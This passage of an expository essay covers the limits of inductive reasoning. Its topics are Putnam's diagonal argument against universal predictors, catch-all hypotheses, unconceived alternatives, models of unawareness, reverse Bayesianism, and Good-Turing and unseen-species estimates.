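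The sequence is computable for any computable predictor, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. Adding this sequence to the predictor's list of hypotheses produces a new predictor, which fails on a new sequence. The program for the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor's, so a predictor whose program takes a million bits fails on some sequence that a program of just over a million bits can generate.

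The proof rules out a computable reasoner whose prior knowledge prepares it for every computable pattern. It doesn't imply that a good predictor will often fail, because there is no obvious reason to expect a natural sequence to contradict a particular predictor at every step. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce such a sequence.

### Attempts to escape Putnam's argument

Solomonoff's prior covers every computable pattern, and it avoids Putnam's argument by not being computable. Its defenders reply that a computer can at least approximate it. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines whether this is enough. As described earlier, a computer's estimates of the prior probability of any data can only rise, but its predictions can rise or fall. Some of the priors that a computer can approach from below in this way do nearly as well as any other such prior, so Putnam's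 argument doesn't apply to the priors themselves.

A version of the argument does apply to the predictions, though, because the user must eventually stop calculating and make one. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. Without such a rule, nobody could program the method. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method" and recommends thinking hard about which assumptions a method makes, since it must make some.

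Even an uncomputable learner that covered every computable pattern might not be complete, because the world could produce data that no computer could. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

Putnam thought scientists could already avoid this problem. They propose theories over time, and at each moment they can accept the first proposed theory that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, they will eventually accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, objects that this only shifts the problem to where the proposals come from. No computer can produce a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis, so Putnam has to assume that they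 come from somewhere else, perhaps from creative intuition. A Bayesian learner with the same help could do just as well, though both methods would still depend on somebody thinking of the true theory.

A reasoner might instead start with a language that can state any scientific hypothesis, and give every sentence in it a probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this causes problems if the language includes arithmetic. One natural requirement is that every truth of arithmetic should have a probability of 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula can do that. So the probabilities can't be defined in arithmetic, which means that no computer can calculate them either. The paper then weakens the requirements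 so that they depend on what can be proved instead of what is true. The probabilities can then be defined, but a computer still can't calculate them.

### A hypothesis for everything else

If a list of theories can't include every possibility, its last entry could be "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this idea in 1970, and philosophers call such an entry the catch-all hypothesis. Including it gives the true theory some probability even when nobody has thought of that theory. When evidence counts against the known theories, some of the probability they lose can go to the catch-all.

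To update the catch-all's probability by Bayes' rule, though, the learner needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose the learner gives the catch-all a prior of 1%, divides the other 99% equally between the fair coin and the 60% coin, and then sees 70 heads in 100 flips.

| What the catch-all is taken to mean | Its probability after the flips |
|---|---|
| The coin lands heads 70% of the time | 15% |
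| Any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 2% |
| The coin lands heads 90% of the time | practically zero |

"None of the above" is compatible with all three rows. Someone can choose the middle row for a coin because they know roughly what the alternatives are, but a nineteenth-century astronomer could not have chosen a row for gravity. General relativity predicts the drift in Mercury's orbit, whereas the hypothesis "some theory other than Newton's" makes no specific prediction. To calculate that hypothesis's likelihood, the astronomer would have needed a list of the other theories and their probabilities, which nobody had.

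The catch-all doesn't affect comparisons between known theories. The astronomer could still have judged that Newton's theory was a thousand times as probable as a particular rival, but could not have calculated that Newton's theory was 99% probable.

### What past failures suggest about present theories

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that, for fundamental theories, the catch-all (the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of) should get substantial probability. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones, and Stanford claims that they have repeatedly failed to. According to *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025), he infers that later scientists' fundamental theories will include some that nobody has yet conceived.

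The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a similar worry about light. Physicists treated evidence that light is not a stream of particles as proof that it is a wave. Duhem asked whether light had to be one or the other. Quantum theory later described light in a way that fits neither account.

Critics have replied that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative even when science as a whole does not, an objection that Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. The objection is fair against examples that concern only one scientist, but it is less convincing against the example of gravity, because nobody had thought of general relativity in 1850.

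Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as a combination of two older ones. The first is that the data never single out one theory, and the second is that present theories will probably turn out false because past theories did. The standard reply to the second from defenders of science is that new theories usually keep much of what made the old ones successful. For example, engineers still use Newton's laws to send spacecraft to other planets. A theory nobody has thought of may therefore change predictions in familiar conditions very little, even if it overturns what people believe about space and time.

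Stanford's argument is itself an induction, and it assumes that today's scientists resemble past ones. Far more people now work in science, with much better instruments, so they may miss fewer alternatives, but their theories concern things further from ordinary experience. The history supports giving the catch-all a substantial probability in fundamental physics, but it is too short and varied to determine a figure.

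### Representing someone who is unaware

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it improbable, and the usual models of knowledge have trouble expressing the difference. The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) argued in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that these models can't represent it at all. Such a model lists the possible states of the world and represents what people know by the states they can rule out. The argument uses four assumptions:

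1. If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
2. If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware that you are unaware of it.
3. You can never know that you are unaware of a particular thing.
4. You know everything that is true in all the possible states.

Suppose Ann has never thought of the possibility that her coin is magnetic. Let F be the fact that she is unaware of this possibility. By the second assumption, she is unaware of F. By the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know F. But by the third, "Ann doesn't know F" is true in every state, so by the fourth, she knows that she doesn't know F. This is a contradiction, so under these assumptions Ann can't be unaware of magnetic coins or of anything else.

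It is natural to question the fourth assumption, since it also makes people logically omniscient in Hintikka's model. It lets Ann reason about every state on the modeller's list, including states that mention magnets. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that anyone who is really unaware of something must violate this assumption, and that one therefore can't use it to refute the model. Rathke replaces it with a weaker version that permits unawareness. Other economists give each person a smaller list of states, described only in terms the person has thought of.

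### Adding a possibility to the list

Suppose Ann does eventually think of a new hypothesis. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses she already has. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. When a new possibility joins the list, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same factor, so their odds against each other stay the same. This is the reverse of what Bayes' rule does when a possibility is ruled out, which is to scale up the probabilities of the rest.

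After 100 flips of the 70% coin, for example, the learner favours the 60% coin over the fair coin by 430 to 1. If it then thinks of the 70% coin, those odds should stay the same. This rule doesn't determine how much probability the 70% coin should get. If the learner has kept a record of the flips, it can work this out by pretending that it gave all three coins a prior of one third and applying Bayes' rule to the old data, which brings the 70% coin to about 90%. But the prior of one third is a judgement made after seeing the data, and someone who invents a hypothesis to fit the data can easily give it too high a prior.

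The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can also change the odds between old ones. Suppose Ann thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased. She then realises for the first time that the coin's owner might be a conjuror. She thinks there is an even chance of this, and that a conjuror would use a biased coin 80% of the time. If the owner isn't a conjuror, the odds remain even. Her probability that the coin is biased should now be 65%, although she has seen no new flips and thought of no new kind of coin.

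A defender of the rule can reply that Ann first added a possibility and then drew on what she knew about conjurors, and that the rule covers only the first step. This reply saves the rule but makes it less useful, because new ideas usually connect with things people already know. Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out some old possibilities.

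In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out that a new possibility always comes as a surprise, yet people learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely. A traveller in an unfamiliar country, for example, expects to meet things they haven't thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) represent this expectation as a belief about the chance of discovering something one can't yet imagine. One can sometimes measure that chance.

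### Estimating the chance of something new

A mechanic has recorded the causes of 1,000 breakdowns. Some causes came up many times, but 40 of them came up exactly once. A formula due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good then gives the chance that the next breakdown will have a cause that isn't in the records:

Chance of something new ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

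This works because any breakdown in the records can be treated as the next one after the other 999. Its cause is new if it appears nowhere else in the records, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 breakdowns. If another 20 causes each came up twice, the estimate's typical error is about 0.9 percentage points.

The mechanic could therefore give a prior of about 4% to a catch-all hypothesis, "some cause not yet on the list". This is much better than guessing, and it doesn't require knowing what the missing causes are. But the mechanic still can't say how likely a missing cause is to produce a particular rattle, so the catch-all has no definite likelihood.

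Predicting further ahead is harder. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell the story of Corbet, a naturalist who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once each, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later improved on Fisher's answer. If the future sample is t times as large as the present one, their formula is

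New species ≈ t × (seen once) − t² × (seen twice) + t³ × (seen three times) − …

For another two years, t is 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − …, or 75 new species. The table shows the formula's results for other periods, calculated from the species that Corbet caught up to 15 times.

| Further trapping | t | New species predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 45 |
| 2 years | 1 | 75 |
| 4 years | 2 | 8,388 |

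The last figure is absurd, since the records it comes from cover only 435 species. Leaving out the species he caught 15 times would change it to minus 188,220. When t is more than 1, its powers grow quickly, so small chance variations in the later counts outweigh everything else.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by giving less weight to the later terms. They prove that it then gives reliable predictions for future samples up to about log n times as large as the present one, where n is the number of observations so far. They also prove that no method can do substantially better for every possible population. Because the limit is logarithmic, doubling that multiple with the same guarantee requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 observations to a million.

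*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that if the present sample has n observations and the future sample is r times as large, with r fixed, the best achievable squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(r+1)). Reducing that error tenfold requires about 10 times as many observations when r is 1, about 100 times as many when r is 3, and about 100,000 times as many when r is 9.

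The total number of unseen kinds cannot be estimated without further assumptions. A million kinds of butterfly could each make up one in a billion of the population. Together they would be only 0.1% of the population, so a naturalist who caught a hundred butterflies would probably catch none of them. Methods for estimating the total therefore assume that no kind is rarer than some known frequency.

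All these results assume that the future will be like the past. More precisely, they assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same population, or a random draw from a fixed collection. Corbet's records would be a poor guide if he moved his traps to another island, or if someone cut down the forest. Scientific theories fit the assumption even less well, because scientists don't draw them at random from a fixed population, and each theory affects which ones people think of next.

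The estimates also give every new kind the same importance. Of the 4% of breakdowns with a new cause, most might need only a new fuse, but one might be a brake fault, and the mechanic can't tell from the percentage which to expect. If customers start to buy electric cars, even the 4% will be out of date, because a thousand breakdowns of petrol engines don't show how often a battery will fail in a way nobody has seen.
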